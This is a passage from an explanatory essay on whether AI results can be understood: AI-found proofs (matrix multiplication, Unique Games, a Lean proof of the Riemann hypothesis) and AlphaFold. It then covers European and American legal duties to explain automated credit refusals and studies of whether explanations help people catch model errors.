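One result concerned matrix multiplication. The usual way of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ operations, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by eight. OpenAI's model proved that about *n*^(9/4) operations are enough, which lowers that factor to about 4.8. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the new ideas in OpenAI's release, describes the proof as a 13-page non-constructive argument, meaning that it shows fast methods exist without giving one.

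By the end of the month, Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, had set one out. Pass starts from a step in OpenAI's proof that obtains several products of polynomials from fewer multiplications. A small example shows part of the trick. Suppose we want to multiply A = 3 + 2*z* by 5, by 4 and by 1, using only two multiplications. We combine the numbers first:

A × (5 − 4*z*) = 15 − 2*z* − 8*z*²

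A × (4 − *z*) = 12 + 5*z* − 2*z*²

Multiplying the second result by *z* only shifts its terms by one place. Adding the shifted result to the first cancels everything that involves 4A, leaving 15 + 10*z* − 3*z*² − 2*z*³. The first two terms are 5A, and the last two are −A shifted by two places. Subtracting the first result from 5A leaves 12*z* + 8*z*², which is 4A shifted by one place, so we now have all three products.

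This saves nothing by itself, because the combined inputs are longer than the original ones. But if we combine more polynomials in the same way, a gap of zeros opens up in the middle of the sum, and part of one further product fits into the gap. That gives *c* + 2 results from *c* multiplications. By repeating the trick in many variables, Pass gets an exponent as close as anyone likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*)

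For *c* = 10 this is about 2.367, already below 2.371, the record before OpenAI's work. For large *c* the two logarithms are close to 3/*c* and 2/*c*, so the formula approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. A reader can now see where the number comes from. (The method is of no practical use, because it pays off only for matrices of absurd size.)

Other researchers reworked the proof in different ways, without needing to know how OpenAI's model had found it. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, replaced the proof's main tool with another and extended the result from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) also extends the result to every field, and proves that no combination of the ingredients in its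 argument can give an exponent below 9/4. Proving this is close to an intervention in mathematics, since it identifies what the ingredients contribute and what they can't achieve.

In November, three researchers did this kind of work before publishing. If each link in a network has a length, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), gives a method that finds one without random choices, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. The best earlier method without random choices was very nearly as fast, but nobody had closed the gap in decades of trying.

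Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the researchers' account of how they produced the proof. OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and the researchers carefully verified them, then simplified and clarified them. Simplifying a proof requires knowing which parts are unnecessary, so this is better evidence that the researchers understood it than a computer check would have been.

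### The Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI's model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, but that proof has been harder to understand. The conjecture concerns equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, such as *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 4, where only the remainder after dividing by some large number *p* counts. If all the equations can hold at once, solving them is easy, because choosing a value for one unknown determines the values of those connected to it. Subhash Khot conjectured that if only 99 per cent can hold at once, finding values that satisfy even 1 per cent is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has a fast general method.

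Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In messages that Aaronson published the day after the release, she called OpenAI's paper "horribly written" and impossible to read without AI help. The proof depends on a new code, a redundant way of writing down a candidate solution so that spot checks can expose a false one. She called it "completely new", "bizarre" and "alien craziness".

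She then spent weeks on the proof with Khot, other experts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces the summary of her 4 November lecture, in which she calls the innovation "Hadamard with a noise test". Researchers had already tried to use the Hadamard code, a standard one, for this conjecture. In under a month, she went from calling the construction alien to describing it as a variation on something her colleagues knew.

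Her three-hour lecture covered where earlier attempts had got stuck and how the new tree-based code avoids those problems. She didn't get to the soundness analysis, the argument that a problem with no solution can't produce equations that look nearly solvable. The proof needs that analysis, and experts are still working on readable accounts of the whole proof.

Some of the difficulty came from poor writing, which makes a result opaque however simple or complex the reasoning is, and which better writing can fix. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) contrasts OpenAI, which released undigested papers, with Anthropic, which paid the computer scientists Virginia Williams and Josh Alman to write up its model's work for human readers before anyone announced it. That model had supplied the crucial idea for two other famous problems. A third AI proof resolved a conjecture about quantum computing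 that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2009, and four researchers wrote a clear exposition within days of its announcement.

### Checked by computer, understood by nobody

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, defines a formal proof as a list of statements in which each statement A is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, B and "B implies A". A proof checker such as Lean confirms every step. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, says that an expert still has to read the Lean code for the theorem and make sure that it expresses the intended claim.

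This is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, because stating it takes only a few lines of Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November after working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), the organisations behind Lean and its main library confirmed the proof the next day and expressed full confidence in it.

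*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's reaction: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". An easier theorem illustrates the understanding he is missing. The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A proof checker will accept this because *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)². A person can also draw an *n*-by-*n* square of dots, add an L-shaped border of 2*n* + 1 dots along two sides, and see the next square. She can then work out what the same step would add to a cube.

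Anyone can inspect any line of the Riemann proof, like any parameter of a neural network, without understanding the whole. But the proof checker has established that the theorem is true, whereas inspecting the network's parameters doesn't ensure that its next answer will be right. In the terms Babic and colleagues use for automated decisions, the Lean proof justifies believing the Riemann hypothesis without explaining it.

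De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be shareable, intelligible and a source of understanding. By that definition, Alpöge hasn't produced one. This seems to me a dispute over the word "proof", since the hypothesis is true either way, but they are right to value those qualities.

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens by quoting the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematicians to care less about being first and more about giving each result its "right proof rather than its first proof".

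The length of the Riemann proof is weak evidence that people couldn't understand the theorem. Landymore reports that a written version would be about 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge bets most of it is unnecessary. Claude may have taken a far longer route than the theorem requires, much as Wolfram's random search found tangled patterns where a simple one would have worked.

### Protein structures without a theory of folding

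Mathematicians can try to shorten a long proof, but biologists who use AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, have no equivalent to work on. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In a 2020 competition whose organisers kept the experimental answers secret, AlphaFold 2 typically placed the protein's backbone to within about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next-best method was off by nearly three ångströms. DeepMind has since published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

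AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines this evidence with patterns it learned from known structures, and gives each part of its prediction a confidence score. A biologist can compare the predicted shape with X-ray data or use it to look for drugs, but can't tell from the coordinates why the chain folds that way.

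No one has extracted a general theory of folding from the network either. In 2022 Carlos Outeiral and colleagues compared the folding pathways implied by AlphaFold 2 and seven other prediction methods with laboratory data. The methods captured some information about the pathways, but predicted them less accurately than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length. But James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov reported the same year that AlphaFold could rank candidate shapes accurately without data from related proteins, which suggests that it has learned an approximation of the energy that physical folding minimises. If so, the network contains part of a theory of folding that no one has written down.

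Researchers can still change one amino acid and rerun AlphaFold, but that explains AlphaFold's prediction, not how the protein folds. AlphaFold is therefore a good example for Weinberger's argument. Its predictions are accurate and extremely useful, and scientists would have lost a great deal by waiting for a version that came with a theory of folding.

### How much people can learn

These cases show that people can learn some of what superhuman systems discover, but not how much they can't learn. Before showing any concepts to grandmasters, Schut and colleagues discarded those that a weaker program couldn't learn. Mathematicians chose which of OpenAI's proofs to study, and people don't publish expositions of proofs they failed to understand. A fairer estimate would come from picking fifty of the 372 results at random and recording, a year later, how many a specialist could explain to colleagues.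 That estimate would still cover only mathematics, where every result comes with a proof that people can study.

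## What laws ask for and what explanations do for users

A mathematician who can't follow a proof can still rely on a proof checker, but an applicant refused a loan has no such check, so she depends on what the law lets her ask. If critics of regulation are right, lawmakers have demanded explanations that no capable system can supply. Two European laws and one American regulation show what lawmakers have asked for.

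### A refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a contract for €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy and told CK little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

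A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought the firm had to disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. She also wanted a list of the scores the firm had calculated with the same rule over a year, so that she could check all this. The court then asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR requires.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used, even if the calculation is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because people can't readily understand either. The court added that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

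A lender can find that out by intervention. The invented lender could tell its applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 40,000, with no missed payment, or in an unflagged postcode. The words "actually applied" also rule out rationalisations, such as the reason given in the letter, that she had been in her job for too short a time.

According to the judges, the main purpose of this right is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR therefore entitles people to information they can use to object, not to a copy of the model. The judges also ruled that a firm claiming a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests in each case. Austria therefore can't apply a general rule that trade secrets come first.

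### The AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* also applies when a person makes the decision based on the output of a high-risk system. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, notes that high-risk systems include those that judge people's creditworthiness.

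This is a request for the main reasons behind one decision and the software's part in it. A lender could truthfully answer that its network gave the applicant a score of 8, that the loan officer refuses nearly everyone below 10, and that she looked at nothing else. It is less clear whether the "main elements" include the factors behind the score. According to one of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and a score alone would hardly do that.

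It is also unclear when people can start using this right. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Article 86 applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk won't apply to credit scoring and similar uses until 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before then, although the amended text doesn't settle this.

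### American refusal letters

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The current rule is in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days to send a refused applicant either the specific, principal reasons or a notice that she may ask for them. The lender may not simply tell her that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

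Under the official comments on the rule, the lender's reasons must accurately describe factors it actually scored. The lender must name every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The comments set no fixed number of reasons but suggest that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

They also describe two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. The table applies both methods to the invented lender, using made-up averages.

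| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 18 | 20 | 15 |
| Missed payments | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Postcode | −6 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Total | 8 | 16.5 | 10 |

Compared with all applicants, she lost 4.5 points on her postcode and 2 each on income and missed payments. Compared with those who just passed, she lost 3 on her postcode and 2 on missed payments but gained 3 on income, so a letter based on this comparison wouldn't mention income. Both letters would be accurate, since they answer different contrastive questions of the kind Lipton described. But the second would leave out that another 4,000 of income would have got her the loan.

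Regulation B requires lenders to give the main reasons for one decision, but with less detail about each reason than the European judges required. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the applicant's was too short.

Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused customer all the data that the AI used, and give her a way to correct mistakes. The data may reveal that the bank has confused her with someone else, but it doesn't explain the refusal, because it doesn't show which items mattered.

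### Whether regulators demand the impossible

None of these rules requires a complete account of a model. The European judges rejected a complete account as unhelpful, and American officials doubt that giving more than four reasons helps. Rao's theorem about regulation therefore doesn't apply to these rules, because it concerns explanations that match a model almost perfectly.

The rules are harder to apply to the lender whose network adds up 2,000 small facts. Regulation B assumes that a refusal has principal reasons, but this lender's refusals may have none unless the small facts fall into a few groups that people have a name for.

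The CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. The National Law Review reports that, under the CFPB's circular, a lender can't be complying with the law if its model is too opaque for it to give those reasons. On that reading, the lender would have to change its model, which is what Weinberger feared.

In a 2025 Federal Register notice, the CFPB withdrew that circular and about 66 other guidance documents to reduce burdens on companies. It also announced that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require. But the circular only interpreted Regulation B, and the duty to give specific reasons remains.

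Regulators can generally require explanations without demanding the impossible, but a rule that requires the main reasons for a decision can exclude a model whose decisions have no main reasons. How much accuracy would be lost depends on the task. Lenders may lose little, since readable and unreadable models did equally well in FICO's competition on home-equity credit. A hospital that reads scans with a neural network could lose much more under a similar rule.

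### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Legislators and engineers often assume that people who can see how a model works will use it better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports randomised experiments that tested this on 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with advice from a model that used either two or eight features of each flat. Some participants saw how the model weighted the features, while others saw a black box that made the same predictions.

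People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following its advice when that would have helped. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. For instance, the model priced a small flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it added a large sum for each bathroom. The researchers suspect that seeing the weights overloaded people with information. If they are right, warning people that the flat was unusual would have helped more than showing them the weights.

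A readable model may be valuable to its developers without helping the people who receive its advice, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the case of the pneumonia patients. In that case, specialists found a dangerous error by studying the whole model before anyone used it, and they already knew that asthma is dangerous. The people pricing flats were members of the public who judged one prediction after another.

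Explanations can also make bad advice more persuasive. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this with people who used an AI's help to judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test. An explanation made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They were no more accurate than people who saw only the answer and the AI's confidence in it.

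In a study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in December 2023, 457 American clinicians used written cases and chest X-rays to diagnose the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. They were right 73 per cent of the time without AI. Advice from a good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on.

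The researchers also built biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Advice from these models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. With explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small difference could have been due to chance. The explanations often highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the disease, but most clinicians didn't act on this warning.

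The broadest survey of this research, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, and explanations made no detectable difference. This comparison is demanding, because a doctor with AI may outperform a doctor without it and still do worse than the AI alone. The experiments also predate today's models and included both good and bad explanations.

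In five experiments with 731 people, published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had an AI suggest solutions to mazes. Explanations reduced blind acceptance of wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. A line drawn through the maze makes the answer easy to check because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations of AI predictions don't make checking this easy. A heat map, for example, shows a doctor which parts of an image influenced the network's prediction, but she still has to work out whether the diagnosis is right.

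A reason for refusing credit can be easy to check, like the line through the maze. If the lender cites a missed payment and the applicant has never missed one, she can spot the mistake without knowing anything about the model. Errors in credit reports are fairly common. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2013 that of 1,001 people who checked their credit reports with help from researchers, about one in five got at least one error corrected, and about one in twenty moved into a better risk category as a result. So although the user studies are strong evidence against expecting explanations to keep advisers' clients alert, they are weak evidence against giving reasons to people who can check them against their own lives.

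### Testing as a substitute

If explanations often fail to improve decisions, regulators could require evidence that a system works rather than an explanation. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Trials and experience had shown that both drugs helped.

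London adds that medical theories are often wrong, so a doctor who trusts a good explanation more than a good trial may harm her patients. For example, people who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they have extra heartbeats, so doctors expected the drugs encainide and flecainide, which suppress extra heartbeats, to save lives. But in a trial with about 1,500 patients, 63 died among those who took the drugs and 26 among those who took a placebo.

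A much larger trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard breast screening or to screening in which software helped radiologists read the scans. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44 per cent less reading, according to results published in 2025. The trial established this more convincingly than any theory of how the network recognises a tumour could have. But the radiologists could look at the suspicious areas themselves, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the software worked without radiologists.

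Geoffrey Hinton put the case for testing more starkly in 2020. He asked people to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but cures 90 per cent of its patients and a human surgeon who cures 80 per cent. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

Most people would presumably not insist on the human surgeon. If the two cure rates hold for the patient who has to choose, they have a good reason, because the AI cures ten more of every 100 such patients. A person who does insist on the human surgeon accepts a much higher risk in return for an explanation that may itself be a rationalisation.

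### When the tests miss the failure

But a success rate is an average over a group of patients. Suppose the AI surgeon cures 95 per cent of patients who have never had an operation and 45 per cent of those who have, while the human surgeon cures 80 per cent of both groups. If nine out of ten patients in the trial have never had an operation, the AI's overall rate is 90 per cent, as in Hinton's example. A patient who has had an operation should still choose the human. At a hospital where half the patients have had one, the AI's rate would drop to 70 per cent.

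Researchers can discover this by reporting results separately for each group, but only if they think to record earlier operations. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a failure affects one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 5 per cent chance of including no cases.

John Zech and colleagues documented a failure of this kind in 2018, when they tested networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. One network, trained on images from two hospital systems, scored 0.93 on new images from those systems but only 0.82 on images from a third. Guessing would score 0.5. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the first two systems, and the network could tell almost perfectly which system an image came from. Ranking patients by hospital system alone would have scored 0.86. Heat maps suggested that one clue to the hospital system was the metal marker that technicians place in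 the corner of an X-ray.

A widely used American warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had a similar problem. Its developer, Epic, reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan, it scored 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

These cases also weaken London's comparison with medicines. Aspirin's chemistry stays fixed, and the bodies it works on are much the same in Vienna and Boston, but a network's input depends on a hospital's scanners and record-keeping, and its developer may replace the network next month. London does recommend using such systems only for tasks people have tested them on, but a hospital may not notice that its task has changed.

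Yet better testing exposed both failures, which nobody had predicted by examining the network. The heat maps added a reason for the failure, which suggested what to test next and which other hospitals might have the same problem. Someone who knows that a network uses the marker can check for the problem at a fourth hospital before the network fails there. Explanation in this role supplements testing, and engineers and auditors need it more than patients do.

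### Explanation as something owed

All these arguments treat an explanation as a tool for getting better results. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a moral right to explanations because they need them to protect their own interests. Employers, courts and welfare agencies hold power over people who often can't go elsewhere. A person has to know the rules so that she can plan to meet them. She also has to know how an official applied them in her case, so that she can challenge a mistake and hold someone responsible. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy.

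The right to an explanation holds even when explanations don't make decisions more accurate. Suppose a welfare agency's software is right 99 per cent of the time, and giving reasons would not improve that figure. A claimant who can't find out why the agency stopped her benefit still can't plan, or learn whether her case is in the remaining 1 per cent. The explanation does have to be usable, so a printout of the agency's network would not be enough.

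In *Rational Opacity*, published by the United Nations University in May 2026, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, makes the more political argument that legitimate power must answer to the people it affects. Marwala writes that a decision can be "statistically optimal and still be unjust" if nobody can explain it, contest it or answer for it. On this view, regulators should examine how systems make decisions as well as whether the results are good. Weinberger's proposal to set goals for a system and check the totals would not meet this standard, because a claimant can't use totals to contest an individual decision.

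Marwala argues that the reasoning inside these systems can't be put into human terms in any meaningful way and that nobody can "fully" explain their decisions, yet he also calls for meaningful explanations for the people affected. These positions are consistent only if an explanation can be meaningful without being full. In that case, a refused applicant can still appeal without a full explanation, contrary to what Marwala suggests, as long as someone can tell her which facts counted against her.

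Babic and colleagues would replace the right to an explanation with a right to a justification. This would protect people from bad rules, but it would be less useful to a loan applicant whose file contains another person's debts. Even if the rule for refusing heavily indebted applicants is justified, she needs to know that the lender applied it to her.

### Accepting a less capable system

In an essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Hamilton Mann advises leaders to put explainability first wherever a wrong decision could do serious harm, as in health care or law, even if the system performs somewhat worse. This is a common rule of thumb, but high stakes alone can't determine whether to follow it, because each additional mistake by a weaker system could also do serious harm. Hinton's surgeon works in the conditions where Mann would favour explanation, and insisting on it there would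 lead to more deaths.

It matters more who bears the loss and who gets to choose. A cancer patient who picks an AI surgeon benefits from its accuracy herself, and she can choose to go without an explanation. The hospital owes her honest evidence about the AI's results with patients like her. A borrower who is refused a loan made no such choice. The lender chose the model, largely for its own benefit, and the borrower bears the consequences.

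Other applicants have a stake too, because a less accurate model wrongly refuses some people a better one would approve. Suppose the invented lender has 10,000 applicants and gets 74 per cent of decisions right with its network and 73 per cent with a short scoring rule, so the scoring rule makes 100 more mistakes. Suppose also that the lender refuses 4,000 people, and that 5 per cent of those refusals, or 200, result from errors in the file that a specific reason would expose. If half of those 200 people notice the error and get the decision reversed, the scoring rule is as accurate as the network after appeals.

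If fewer people appeal successfully, the scoring rule really is worse, and only the duty to explain can justify using it. In an institution that people can't easily avoid, it is reasonable to lose one percentage point of accuracy so that 4,000 people know where they stand. Losing ten points would be hard to defend, since 1,000 more people would get the wrong decision, and many of them would be wrongly refused.

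The lender may not have to switch to the weaker model. It should first try to answer its applicants with the network it has, by rerunning their files with different data, as the European judges suggested. The duty to explain gives the lender a reason to switch only if those reruns produce nothing that an applicant could check, act on or dispute.
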